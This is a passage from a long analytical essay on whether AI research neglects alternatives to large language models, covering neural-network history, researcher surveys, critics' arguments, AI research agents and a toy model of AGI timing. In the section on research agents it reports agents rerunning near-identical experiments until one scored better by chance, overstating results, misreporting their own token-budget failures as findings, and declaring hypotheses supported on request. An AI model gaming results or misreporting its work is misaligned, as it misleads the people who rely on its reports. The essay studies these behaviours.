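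Both views can be right, because they concern approaches at different stages. A benchmark helps an outsider whose system is ready to win, but hurts one whose idea will produce poor results for ten years before it works. Who designs the benchmark also matters. Chollet's puzzle prize, for example, was an attempt to create a benchmark on which something other than a bigger LLM would win.

Research on other approaches to AI stayed roughly level while deep learning soared, so their share of research fell. Koch and Peterson estimated these trends for five approaches, using 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They write that the other approaches "effectively faded away" after 2013, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats this, even though the estimates show no such decline in the amount of research. The estimates can't show whether the other approaches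 would have grown if deep learning had failed.

### Would more effort have brought deep learning forward?

AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, which was 23 years older, and this is the best evidence that the field lacked chips and data rather than ideas. LeNet had about 10,000 adjustable connection strengths and AlexNet had 60 million, 6,000 times as many. Sejnowski wrote in 1987 that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, a network 6,000 times larger would take about 19 years to become as affordable, not counting the cost of training it on many more images.

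The officials who had dealt with Rosenblatt also doubted that money was the obstacle. Marshall Yovits, who had managed ONR's support, thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with 1960s technology. Denicoff believed that any programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress in the first few years. Both had worked for the agency that declined to pay for the larger machine, which gave them a reason to believe that money was not the obstacle.

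More research effort would more plausibly have sped up backpropagation than AlexNet. Researchers knew in the 1960s that they needed a way to train several layers, and finding one took mathematics more than computing power. At Sejnowski's rate, NETtalk's 12-hour training run would have taken about 50 days on a machine of the same price ten years earlier, which is tedious but possible. Since others had found the method before 1986, a larger community might well have noticed it sooner.

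Researchers also had to build the ImageNet dataset, and Andrew Ng and his students had to show, in 2007, that graphics chips designed for video games could greatly speed up neural network training. If more researchers had believed in neural networks, they might have done both earlier, but probably not decades earlier, because ImageNet depended on a new online market for cheap labour and the chips were improving quickly.

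In 1988, DARPA considered a proposal to spend $390 million on neural networks over eight years, which came out of a study it had commissioned. It approved $33 million over 28 months. The bet, as its deputy director of research explained it, was that large networks might do well on large problems even though small ones did poorly on small problems. He admitted that no theory supported this. Much the same bet later produced LLMs, but if Sejnowski's trend continued, computing cost about 60,000 times as much in 1988 as in 2012, and the full $390 million couldn't have made up that difference.

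More researchers would probably have shortened the wait for backpropagation more than the wait for AlexNet, but there doesn't seem to be a credible estimate of either delay. The effect of having fewer researchers is easier to see. AlexNet came only five years after Ng's demonstration, partly because Hinton had been working on neural networks since the 1970s. If everybody had quit in 1995, somebody would first have had to relearn how to train networks. The history therefore supports keeping a competent minority on an unpopular approach, but gives much less reason to think that doubling the minority would have helped.

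### Neglect then and now

Research on alternatives to LLMs isn't obviously smaller than neural network research was at its lowest point. LeCun's company alone had about as many staff in June 2026 as there are names on Olazaran's list. But today's alternative research is divided among several approaches, some of which may have only a handful of serious researchers.

A convincing experiment may now cost far more. Chollet told Koch and Peterson that the cost of a training run had risen from $1 million to $100 million. An alternative to LLMs may need a similar budget if it has to beat them at writing or programming, but it needs much less if it can prove itself on small puzzles, as NETtalk did on a thousand words. The choice of test could therefore decide which alternatives are taken seriously.

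Independent funding is more plentiful than it was in Rosenblatt's time. ONR was his main source of support and perhaps the only one, whereas researchers outside LLMs can now approach venture capitalists, chipmakers and at least one very rich philanthropist. It is less clear whether these backers are patient enough. The CIFAR programme had run for eight years when AlexNet appeared in 2012, 26 years after the backpropagation papers of 1986. University posts and fellowships supported researchers for much of that time. A start-up that had raised $1 billion in 1986 would almost certainly have closed, or started selling something else, long before 2012.

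### A case chosen because it won

People retell the story of neural networks because neural networks won. It proves that a neglected approach can be the right one, but not how often that happens. The story would be the same whether half of all neglected approaches eventually succeeded or only one in a hundred. Denicoff had often heard researchers on losing approaches ask for "just one more million dollars", but historians haven't written about most of them.

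We also can't infer from this history that stubborn researchers are likely to be right. Hinton and LeCun persisted and were proved right, but the symbolic researchers who persisted after the 1980s have so far not been vindicated, and in 1995 an outsider would have had trouble telling which group would succeed. LeCun's record is a reason to take his current objections to LLMs seriously, but it is only one success. He and Sutskever both helped bring about the shift to neural networks, and they are now pursuing different replacements for LLMs.

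A fair test would list every approach that had lost favour by some date, such as 1970 or 1995, and find out what became of each. Koch and Peterson's five approaches are a start, and only one of them took off. But all five had been prominent enough to be worth tracking, so the list leaves out ideas that disappeared early.

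## What AI researchers believe about routes to AGI

In the 1970s, about a dozen researchers kept researching neural networks while most of the field preferred symbolic AI. Researchers who doubt LLMs could now do the same for other approaches, so it matters how many there are and what they work on.

### What the surveys asked

The most widely reported survey is by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, which collected 475 responses for a 2025 report on the future of the field. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

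Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as 76% of all 475 respondents. The 76% may represent far fewer people, because respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a third of the 475 answered the questions on AGI, 76% of that group would be about 120 people.

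Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and only 19% worked in corporate research. Academics may be more sceptical. In interviews with 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), academics were more doubtful than staff at frontier laboratories about explosive growth in AI's abilities. Laboratory staff have a financial interest in LLMs, but they also see models that nobody outside has used, so it isn't obvious whose opinion is worth more.

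Live Science also replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". Many respondents probably had LLMs in mind, but "current AI approaches" could cover all of deep learning. "Scaling up" is ambiguous too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AGI will need some of the improvements that many people are already testing on the largest models, and it counts these improvements as evolutions of the current paradigm. Somebody who agrees could have answered "unlikely" and still expect AGI to be built around an LLM. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that wording matters a lot in such surveys.

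AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 62% of those who answered put it at half or more. It's unclear what it would mean for half of a system to be symbolic, and most of the people who chose to answer the questions on reasoning said the topic was relevant to their own research. Still, the answers suggest that neurosymbolic systems have many sympathisers.

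Researchers were also divided before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed language-processing researchers in May and June of that year. The respondents split almost evenly on whether language models understand language, and on whether solving language problems requires building in linguistic structure. When asked to guess their colleagues' answers, they greatly overestimated support for scaling. Someone who privately doubted scaling would therefore have thought the doubt was rarer than it was, which would have made it harder to choose an unpopular topic.

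There doesn't seem to be a 2026 survey directly about which approach will lead to AGI. The closest is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction). In April and May 2026 its organisers asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* doesn't include the answers.

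The panel helps show how outdated AAAI's results are. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, panel members rated the impact AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The share of researchers who doubt scaling has probably fallen since early 2025, but the small rise in the panel's ratings suggests that a year of fast progress changes fewer minds than one might expect.

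### Four critics, and the case for LLMs

Yann LeCun thinks that LLMs work well only where the next step is easy to predict, according to a report of his remarks in Seoul in October 2026 (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He argues that LLMs are good at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict than language. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, whereas nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a task without being trained for it. LeCun therefore expects the next breakthrough to come from world models.

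Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to training AI to imitate people. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he said that LLMs predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should predict what will happen and learn from being wrong. He thinks an LLM has no goal in the outside world, so it has no standard for judging one answer better than another. Patel suggested that imitating people could give a system a head start before it learned from experience. Sutton disagreed, because he doesn't think a system without such a standard has acquired any knowledge.

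François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. He argues that enough training examples can make a system skilled at almost any task, but that intelligence is the ability to learn a new task from very few examples. In October, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his 2024 complaint about OpenAI, long after he had conceded that some LLM-based systems could adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

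Ilya Sutskever complains that LLMs generalise far worse than people do. Speaking to Patel in November 2025, he described a model that does brilliantly on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one, and then brings back the first while fixing the second. He expected current methods to keep improving without ever producing the system he is looking for, one that learns a job by doing it.

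By contrast, 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 expected coding assistants to gradually become systems that do AI research by themselves. A scientist at a frontier laboratory said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". If so, the abilities today's LLMs lack may not matter much, since LLMs will help to invent them. Field and colleagues chose many of their interviewees for an interest in self-improving AI, so this proportion can't be assumed to hold across the field.

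Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that more computing power alone would turn today's LLMs into AGI. The disagreement is over whether the missing parts can be added to an LLM or whether researchers have to start from something else. The 76% figure doesn't show how opinion divides on that question, because AAAI asked only about scaling.

### Predictions that events have tested

One of LeCun's older arguments has done badly. In talks from 2023 he pointed out that an LLM writes one token at a time, and that each token has some chance, e, of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

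chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in 1,000 tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never undo them, whereas current models often go back and correct a mistake.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel also listed long-term planning as a fundamental weakness. The evaluation group METR tests this by finding the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the figure at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3.1 hours on 8 May, after METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The institute's expert panel had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.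 Developers have released stronger models since.

Chollet designed his puzzles to defeat systems that rely on memory. In December 2024, six months after he launched the prize, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on them, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this an important jump in ability, but he didn't consider o3 to be AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 was searching through many possible chains of reasoning, which would make it similar to the program search he favours. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the design for outsiders to check his guess.

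In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million reward. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter said 30% or less. Panellists with low forecasts often wrote that LLMs were fundamentally incapable of this and that it would take an entirely new architecture, perhaps a neurosymbolic one. Most of those with high forecasts thought that improved LLMs would be enough if they had help from mathematicians and proof-checking software.

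The second group was right, and about 14 years early. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and a computer checked the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for that month's AI results.

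Some critics of LLMs could claim part of the credit. An LLM that works with a proof checker is neurosymbolic in a loose sense, and the checker provides the standard of right and wrong that Sutton says LLMs lack. These points are reasonable, but if critics credit every LLM success to whatever was attached to the LLM, nobody can test the claim that LLMs are a dead end. LeCun's current position is easier to defend, because he had already granted in October that LLMs were good at mathematics.

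The proof also doesn't show that LLMs will succeed at everything else. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can practise on millions of problems and get reliable feedback each time. A manager may still not be sure, years later, whether a reorganisation was a good idea.

Optimists about LLMs have also overreached. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". As of December 2026, it has not arrived.

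### Objections that still stand

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a critic's essay, claims that LLMs have made no progress on six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The results above make this hard to believe for planning and generalisation, but some of the other objections have held up much better.

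One ability that current LLMs lack is learning on the job. *From AGI to ASI* describes current models as having frozen parameters, meaning that the numbers a model learned in training no longer change. A new employee who is corrected on Monday should do better on Tuesday and much better by the summer. An LLM can keep written notes and reread them, but the notes don't change the model. Whether good enough notes could substitute for learning is an open question, and quite possibly the most important one for anyone who hopes to have LLMs do whole jobs.

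Large language models also need far more data than people do. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 150 million by the age of 20. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is tens of thousands of times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since people also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution may have given them a head start. Data efficiency matters a great deal in a job where only a few hundred examples exist, but less where data are plentiful or a model can generate its own, as in mathematics.

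LeCun's objection about physical skill also stands, but it isn't clear that it concerns AGI. Driving isn't intellectual work, so the objection applies only if intellectual work depends on the understanding people get from living in a physical world. LeCun believes it does, and 75% of those who answered AAAI's questions on embodied AI agreed that embodiment is important for the future of the field. But nobody has yet used a JEPA world model to build a car that drives itself everywhere either, so his example of a teenager learning to drive is evidence of a gap in AI generally, but not evidence that his approach would fill it.

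### Doubters who work on LLMs

If three quarters of researchers doubt that scaling will produce AGI, one might expect many of them to work on something else. No survey has asked the same people about both their views and their work, so the nearest comparison is with published papers. By the middle definition of alternatives (no LLM at the centre), the five leading conferences in 2025 had roughly one paper on alternatives for every four with a language-model keyword. Going by the topics authors chose for their papers at conferences in 2025 and early 2026, there was nearly one paper on reinforcement learning or neurosymbolic work for every two on LLMs.

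The mismatch is widest for neurosymbolic systems. Most respondents to AAAI's question thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, yet the same conference lists have about 18 papers on LLMs for every one on neurosymbolic and hybrid systems. AAAI's respondents may not be the people who publish at those conferences, but that is very unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

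Much of the explanation may be that most AI researchers aren't trying to build AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that only 23% of AAAI's respondents put the direct pursuit of AGI ahead of designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. If the same people answered both questions, and everyone who put AGI first was a doubter, they would still be only 30% of the doubters. The other doubters have no particular reason to look for another route. They can think that LLMs will never become AGI and still find them useful or interesting to study.

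Someone who wants to build AGI but doubts that LLMs will lead to it may still sensibly work on them. Suppose a researcher gives LLMs a 25% chance of reaching AGI and the best alternative a 5% chance. That researcher would count among AAAI's sceptics, but in Kitcher's model, with 100 researchers and the productivity used in his first example, prize-seekers with these beliefs would all work on LLMs. Doubt about LLMs moves researchers to other routes only if they have enough confidence in an alternative, and the critics are divided among world models, learning from experience, program search and whatever approach Sutskever is pursuing.

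Of the researchers who answered AAAI's questions about the perception of AI, 74% agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. The question was leading, because AAAI asked how the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering research, which presumes that it was. Still, the result is consistent with Chollet's and LeCun's complaints.

Even a small share of researchers switching to other routes might make a difference. In the worked example based on Acemoglu's model, about 9% of researchers working full-time on the neglected technology made up for everyone else's neglect. If 76% of the field are doubters, that is about one doubter in eight. The 9% depends on invented numbers, so it isn't a target for AI. But a survey that asked people what they work on, as well as what they believe, could show how many doubters have already switched and what is stopping the others.

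## Whether AI research agents widen or narrow the search

Some of the doubters may no longer have to change jobs to work on another approach. An AI research agent is an LLM that can write code, run experiments and report the results with little supervision. A researcher can set one to work on an idea that nobody else has time for. If agents make experiments cheap, approaches that could never attract a team might get a proper test. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) hopes that automation will make science faster and cheaper, with thousands of AI scientists working on a single problem.

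Agents could also narrow the search. They learned from much the same text, so a thousand of them might all propose the same few experiments. If each of ten agents has a 10% chance of thinking of a certain neglected idea, the chance that at least one of them does is 65% if they think independently, but only 10% if they all think alike.

Kitcher's model gives some support to the hopeful view. In the example where research was unproductive, the best plan put all 100 researchers on the favourite. If agents doubled everyone's productivity on both methods, the best plan would put 85 on the favourite and 15 on its rival. Prize-seekers, however, would all stay on the favourite until productivity had slightly more than tripled. Agents may well also help LLM research more than its rivals, because their training text presumably contains far more about LLMs than about alternatives such as logic engines.

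### Do agents make the same choices?

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on the same problem. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers had each analysed the same survey data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each agent 20 times, with no memory of previous runs, and compared the results with those of 20 human teams picked at random.

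The agents didn't settle on one standard analysis. The human teams had fitted 342 statistical models, the Codex runs fitted 359 and the Claude Code runs 1,058. Claude Code's main models included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, which the sampled human teams had always entered separately.

To find out how alike the models were, Alizadeh and colleagues listed 174 possible decisions, such as which countries to include, and calculated for each pair of models

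similarity = decisions that both models made ÷ decisions that at least one of them made

| Pair of statistical models | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Both from human teams | about 0.45 |
| Both from Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Both from Codex | 0.70 |
| One from Claude Code, one from Codex | 0.55 |
| One from a human team, one from Codex | 0.45 |
| One from a human team, one from Claude Code | 0.38 |

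By this measure, Codex's models were much more alike than people's. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches the diversity of human teams, which is true of the number of models it fitted. The 0.55 is more worrying, because it means that agents from two rival companies typically made more similar choices than two human analysts did. Both agents also tended to leave out the same countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of the Claude Code runs and 5% of the Codex runs.

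These results all come from one social science question, and the agents were given the data. They had to choose among known statistical methods, whereas someone looking for another route to AGI often has to invent a new method.

The instructions also affected the agents' conclusions. When instructed to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code gave nearly the same estimates as before but declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex did so in only 5, up from 3. A company that asked its agents to confirm that its favourite approach was the best might therefore get that answer even if the experiments were sound.

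### When everybody takes the same advice

Researchers who do their own work may still become more alike if they all consult the same AI. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates this with a landscape model like the ones philosophers use. Each of 100 simulated researchers had a strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions and could see how well it worked. In each round, a researcher either looked for a more successful colleague to copy, tried changing one decision, or asked the AI.

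The AI could advise on only ten of the decisions, and it told everyone to do what the most successful researcher was currently doing. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared it with an otherwise identical community that had no AI.

Access to the AI reduced diversity, measured by how many decisions two researchers differed on over a run, by 25% on average. Whether this did any harm depended on how much the decisions affected one another. In the main version, each decision's contribution depended on that decision and nine others. The advice helped if, on average, no more than two of those ten belonged to the other half of the strategy, and if researchers didn't ask for it too often. If three or more belonged to the other half, the advice was useless at best and harmful with heavy use, because the leader's choices didn't suit what everyone else was doing.

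Some advice about training neural networks probably depends little on the rest of the design. A faster way to feed data to the chips, for example, should help both an LLM and a JEPA world model. But a training recipe that works for transformers might make a spiking network worse, since so many of the other design choices are different.

The advice was most likely to backfire in communities that were already good at exploring. The early gains often turned into losses when each researcher could work on 15 of the 20 decisions alone, but a small gain remained when each could work on only five.

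Fazelpour and colleagues also modelled an AI that looked at each researcher's whole strategy and suggested the single change that would improve it most. This helped with a much wider range of problems, and when researchers used it sparingly, it preserved or slightly increased their diversity. However, the model assumes the AI can predict exactly how well every suggestion will work, which no real system can do. It also assumes researchers recognise bad advice at once, so it probably understates the harm of bad advice.

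The AI that gave everybody the same advice could only pass on what somebody was already doing, so it is more like a tool that recommends best practice than an agent that looks for new methods.

### Ideas for 95 researchers

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the earlier stage at which researchers decide what to work on. In a pilot, an LLM was given the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research idea for each. Four of the 24 got an idea nearly the same as somebody else's, and all four ideas were about measuring uncertainty in medical images.

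For the main test they used 95 researchers from five areas of AI, including video understanding and robotics. They gave the LLM a fuller profile of each person and asked for five ideas. A program then handed out one idea per person, choosing at each step the highest value of

fit to the researcher − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already handed out

Fit and similarity can both be as high as 1.

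| Method | Average similarity between ideas | Average similarity to the closest other idea | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea from a brief profile | 0.331 | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Best-fitting of five ideas | 0.303 | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| One of five, avoiding overlap | 0.294 | 0.608 | 0.773 |

The program made the ideas noticeably less repetitive with almost no loss of fit. Switching to a more capable LLM didn't reduce repetition by itself. When Xu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku with the stronger Claude Sonnet and gave everyone their best-fitting idea, the similarity to the closest other idea rose from 0.663 to 0.689.

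An LLM also judged the fit, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. Sixteen AI researchers compared sets of ideas without knowing which method produced them, and more often preferred the new method's sets for breadth, distinctness and quality. But the experiment compares ways of using an LLM, so it can't show whether the 95 researchers would have come up with more varied ideas on their own. The program also looked for ideas close to each person's past work, so it would rarely suggest program synthesis to an LLM researcher.

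Avoiding overlap requires somebody who can see everyone's ideas. A company with thousands of agents could do this easily, and so could a large funder. Rival companies can't if they keep their plans secret from each other.

### Can agents find anything new?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

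An earlier round in October shows why this could hurt neglected approaches. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent that made a similar mistake while testing a spiking network might report that the approach doesn't work. In Zollman's model, a few misleading results like that can lead everyone to abandon the better option.

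The models are improving quickly. The best average score in Epoch's tests was 65% in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82% in November.

Epoch has also tested whether agents can invent an AI method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics chips, without internet access. The agents had to find a new way to train an LLM after its initial training on text. Epoch compared their work with a method that neither agent had seen, which people had recently published and in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

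After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how new and how good the results were. Newer models still couldn't match the human method, even though they had probably seen the paper in their training data, so having the right idea wasn't enough.

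The comparison is a demanding test for the agents because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded. Most human researchers who spent 3,000 chip-hours on a new idea would presumably fail too. The comparison also covers only one task, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

Automated systems have found unexpected methods elsewhere, mostly where a computer could check each attempt. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of a 1969 method requires. People set the direction by choosing the problem, writing the scoring test and supplying a starting program.

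Language models aren't the only systems that can do research. King describes Adam, a robot that worked on yeast genetics in the 2000s, as the first machine to make scientific discoveries by forming hypotheses and running physical experiments. Adam used logic to represent its hypotheses and the background biology, so a symbolic system was making discoveries years before ChatGPT.

### Where people have pointed the search

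So far, whether an automated search for AI methods goes beyond LLMs has depended on the task people set. Epoch asked for a way to train LLMs, so even a successful result would not have been another route to AGI. ASI-Arch, a system of LLM agents that a Chinese team presented in 2025, ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs that the team called state of the art. But all 106 were language models that replaced the transformer's way of comparing words with one that needs less computation, so they are alternatives only under the loose definition.

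Google has run two well-known searches that had nothing to do with language models and used no LLM agents. One of them, AutoML-Zero (2020), built short programs from basic mathematical operations, changed them at random and kept the ones that scored best. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, even though it started with very few assumptions about AI.

DiscoRL, from 2025, learned a new reinforcement learning rule from the experience of many simulated players in many environments. The rule beat the best hand-designed rules on a set of Atari games. Here too, people had chosen the environments and decided to use reinforcement learning.

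Nobody seems to have given LLM agents a free choice of route to AGI, although this would be the most direct test of whether they widen or narrow the search. An experimenter could cheaply prompt several models, over several hundred runs, to plan a research programme towards AGI, and count how many plans centred on something other than an LLM. Giving the same prompt to a few hundred AI researchers would provide a comparison.

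### Teams of different models

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues for building groups of deliberately different models. Singer and Garzino Demo apply philosophers' arguments for diversity among human researchers to AI. They add that in a varied group some members can make bold guesses while others do the careful checking, whereas a single researcher would find it difficult to do both. They also think diversity should cause fewer problems among AI models than among people, because differences in method don't lead to personal conflict between models.

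Singer and Garzino Demo argue that telling one model to play its own critic isn't enough, because it will have the same gaps in its training when it criticizes as when it writes. Adding randomness to a model's output or instructing it to reason like an economist or a political theorist helps a little. The deepest variety comes from models with different training data or designs, and they mention state space models and neurosymbolic systems as partners for transformers.

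If they are right, LLM companies have a reason to pay for alternatives that may never reach AGI by themselves. A neurosymbolic system could be worth adding to a research team if it made different mistakes from an LLM, even if it made more of them.

However, Singer and Garzino Demo haven't tested such a team. They argue from models of human groups and from episodes in the history of science. One of those episodes is peptic ulcer research, and Radomski and colleagues found that the usual account of it is wrong in important respects.

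The different models may also be hard to find. Claude Code and Codex have different makers, yet they resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. Systems with very different designs exist, but none seems able to do research as well as an LLM, and they won't catch up without investment. The plan can't make up for a shortage of strong alternatives to LLMs, because it depends on having them.

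Agents may also become more alike when they work together. Xu and colleagues cite research in which groups of LLM agents settled on an idea too early because of how they interacted. Singer and Garzino Demo sensibly suggest keeping some groups apart, so that one group publishes a result and another tries to repeat it without seeing how the first one worked. But as in Derex and Boyd's remedy game, separation only helps if the groups don't all start down the same path, and LLM agents with similar habits might do so.

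### Who directs the agents, and what limits them

The companies with the best agents earn most of their AI revenue from LLMs, and they will presumably use most of those agents to improve LLMs. But anyone can rent the models these companies release. Agents that did the work of 20 researchers would more than double research capacity at companies as small as AMI and Ndea, while barely increasing Google's.

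What people reward the agents for matters as much as who directs them. An agent rewarded for a higher benchmark score will keep improving whatever it starts with, like the followers in Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape. Rewarding agents for promising new ideas would need a reliable judge. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that an automated reviewer couldn't be trusted by itself, and Owen and Bye had to check every result their agents reported. If checking each attempt takes an expert a week, one expert can check about 50 a year, however many the agents make.

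Computing power wasn't the bottleneck for today's agents, according to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, and Epoch's results also suggest that good ideas and careful execution were scarcer. That could change as agents improve. Suppose a research group spends 60% of its budget on computing power for experiments and 40% on people. If agents did all the people's work for free, the group could spend its whole budget on computing power, but it could run only 1.67 times as many experiments of the same size. A group that had spent 10% on computing power could run ten times as many. Good agents would therefore do more for approaches that researchers can test on small puzzles, such as program synthesis, than for world models that need long training runs on video.

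## What the balance of effort implies for when AGI arrives

Having nearly all researchers work on LLMs should bring AGI sooner if LLMs can lead to it, and later if they can't. A small example with two routes and invented numbers illustrates how large each effect might be.

### Two routes to AGI

A hypothetical field does 10 units of research a year. The LLM route needs another 20 units and the alternative needs 40. The field can divide its work 95/5 or 80/20 in favour of LLMs. If the LLM route works, AGI arrives as soon as that route gets its 20 units. If it doesn't, everyone finds out in year 5 and immediately switches to the alternative.

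With the 95/5 split, a working LLM route takes 20 ÷ 9.5 = 2.1 years. If the route fails, the alternative has received only 2.5 units by year 5, and the whole field needs another 3.75 years to complete the remaining 37.5 units.

| | 95/5 split | 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| LLM route works | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| LLM route fails | 8.75 years | 8.0 years |

The 80/20 split therefore costs about five months if LLMs work and saves nine if they don't. If p is the chance that the LLM route works, concentration gives the earlier expected date when

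p × 0.39 > (1 − p) × 0.75

which means when p is above about 66%.

The split of effort affects AGI's arrival date less than the argument about it might suggest. If LLMs have a 50% chance of working, the expected date is two months earlier with the 80/20 split than with the 95/5 split. If they have a 90% chance, it is a little over three months earlier with the 95/5 split. Whether LLMs work at all changes the date by five and a half to seven years.

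Neither split is optimal. In this example, the best share for LLMs is √(0.4p ÷ (1 − p)), capped at 100%. When p is 50%, 37% of the work should go to the alternative, though this gains only one month over the 80/20 split. When p is above 71%, all of the work should go to LLMs.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Assumption changed | LLMs fail, 95/5 | LLMs fail, 80/20 | Concentration is better when p exceeds |
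|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75 years | 8.0 years | 66% |
| Failure is obvious once LLMs have had their 20 units | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0% |
| Failure is obvious only in year 10 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 79% |
| People switch steadily over four years | 10.7 | 9.6 | 73% |
| Work on the alternative can at most double each year | 11.7 | 9.2 | 87% |
| Four times the people do only twice the work | 7.9 | 6.8 | 86% |
| Each unit of LLM work also does half a unit for the alternative | 6.4 | 6.0 | 49% |

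The second row is unsurprising, because if the field can tell at once that LLMs have failed, it has to do 60 units of work in total, 20 on LLMs and 40 on the alternative, and the order doesn't matter. Concentration does harm only when people keep working on LLMs after that route has failed. With the 95/5 split, each extra year before the field notices the failure delays AGI by 0.95 years.

Slow switching causes a much longer delay when the alternative has few people to teach newcomers. If everyone retrains at a steady pace, the 80/20 split saves about a year. If work on the alternative can only double each year, the split saves two and a half years. A field that starts from 5% needs more than four years to reach full strength, while one that starts from 20% needs a little over two. In this example, that is the best argument for funding a minority to keep working on the alternative.

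Diminishing returns also strengthen the case for moving researchers to the alternative. If quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles their output, moving 15% of the field away from LLMs barely slows LLM research but doubles the alternative's output. Spillovers weaken the case, because LLM researchers also make progress on the alternative without meaning to.

These rows all assume the same total effort, which defenders of the boom would call the wrong comparison. Suppose that without the boom the field would have done only 5 units of work a year, split 80/20. AGI would have taken 5 years if LLMs worked and 12 if they didn't, so the boom brings the date forward in both cases, despite the worse split.

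That depends on funding staying in the field. If LLMs fail and the field shrinks back to 5 units a year, AGI takes 12.5 years with the boom, half a year longer than without it. If disappointed investors leave and the field shrinks to 2.5 units, AGI takes 20 years. No other change in the example delays AGI as much. The time it takes to recognise failure has the next largest effect, and both matter far more than the exact split of effort.

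### How soon could anyone tell?

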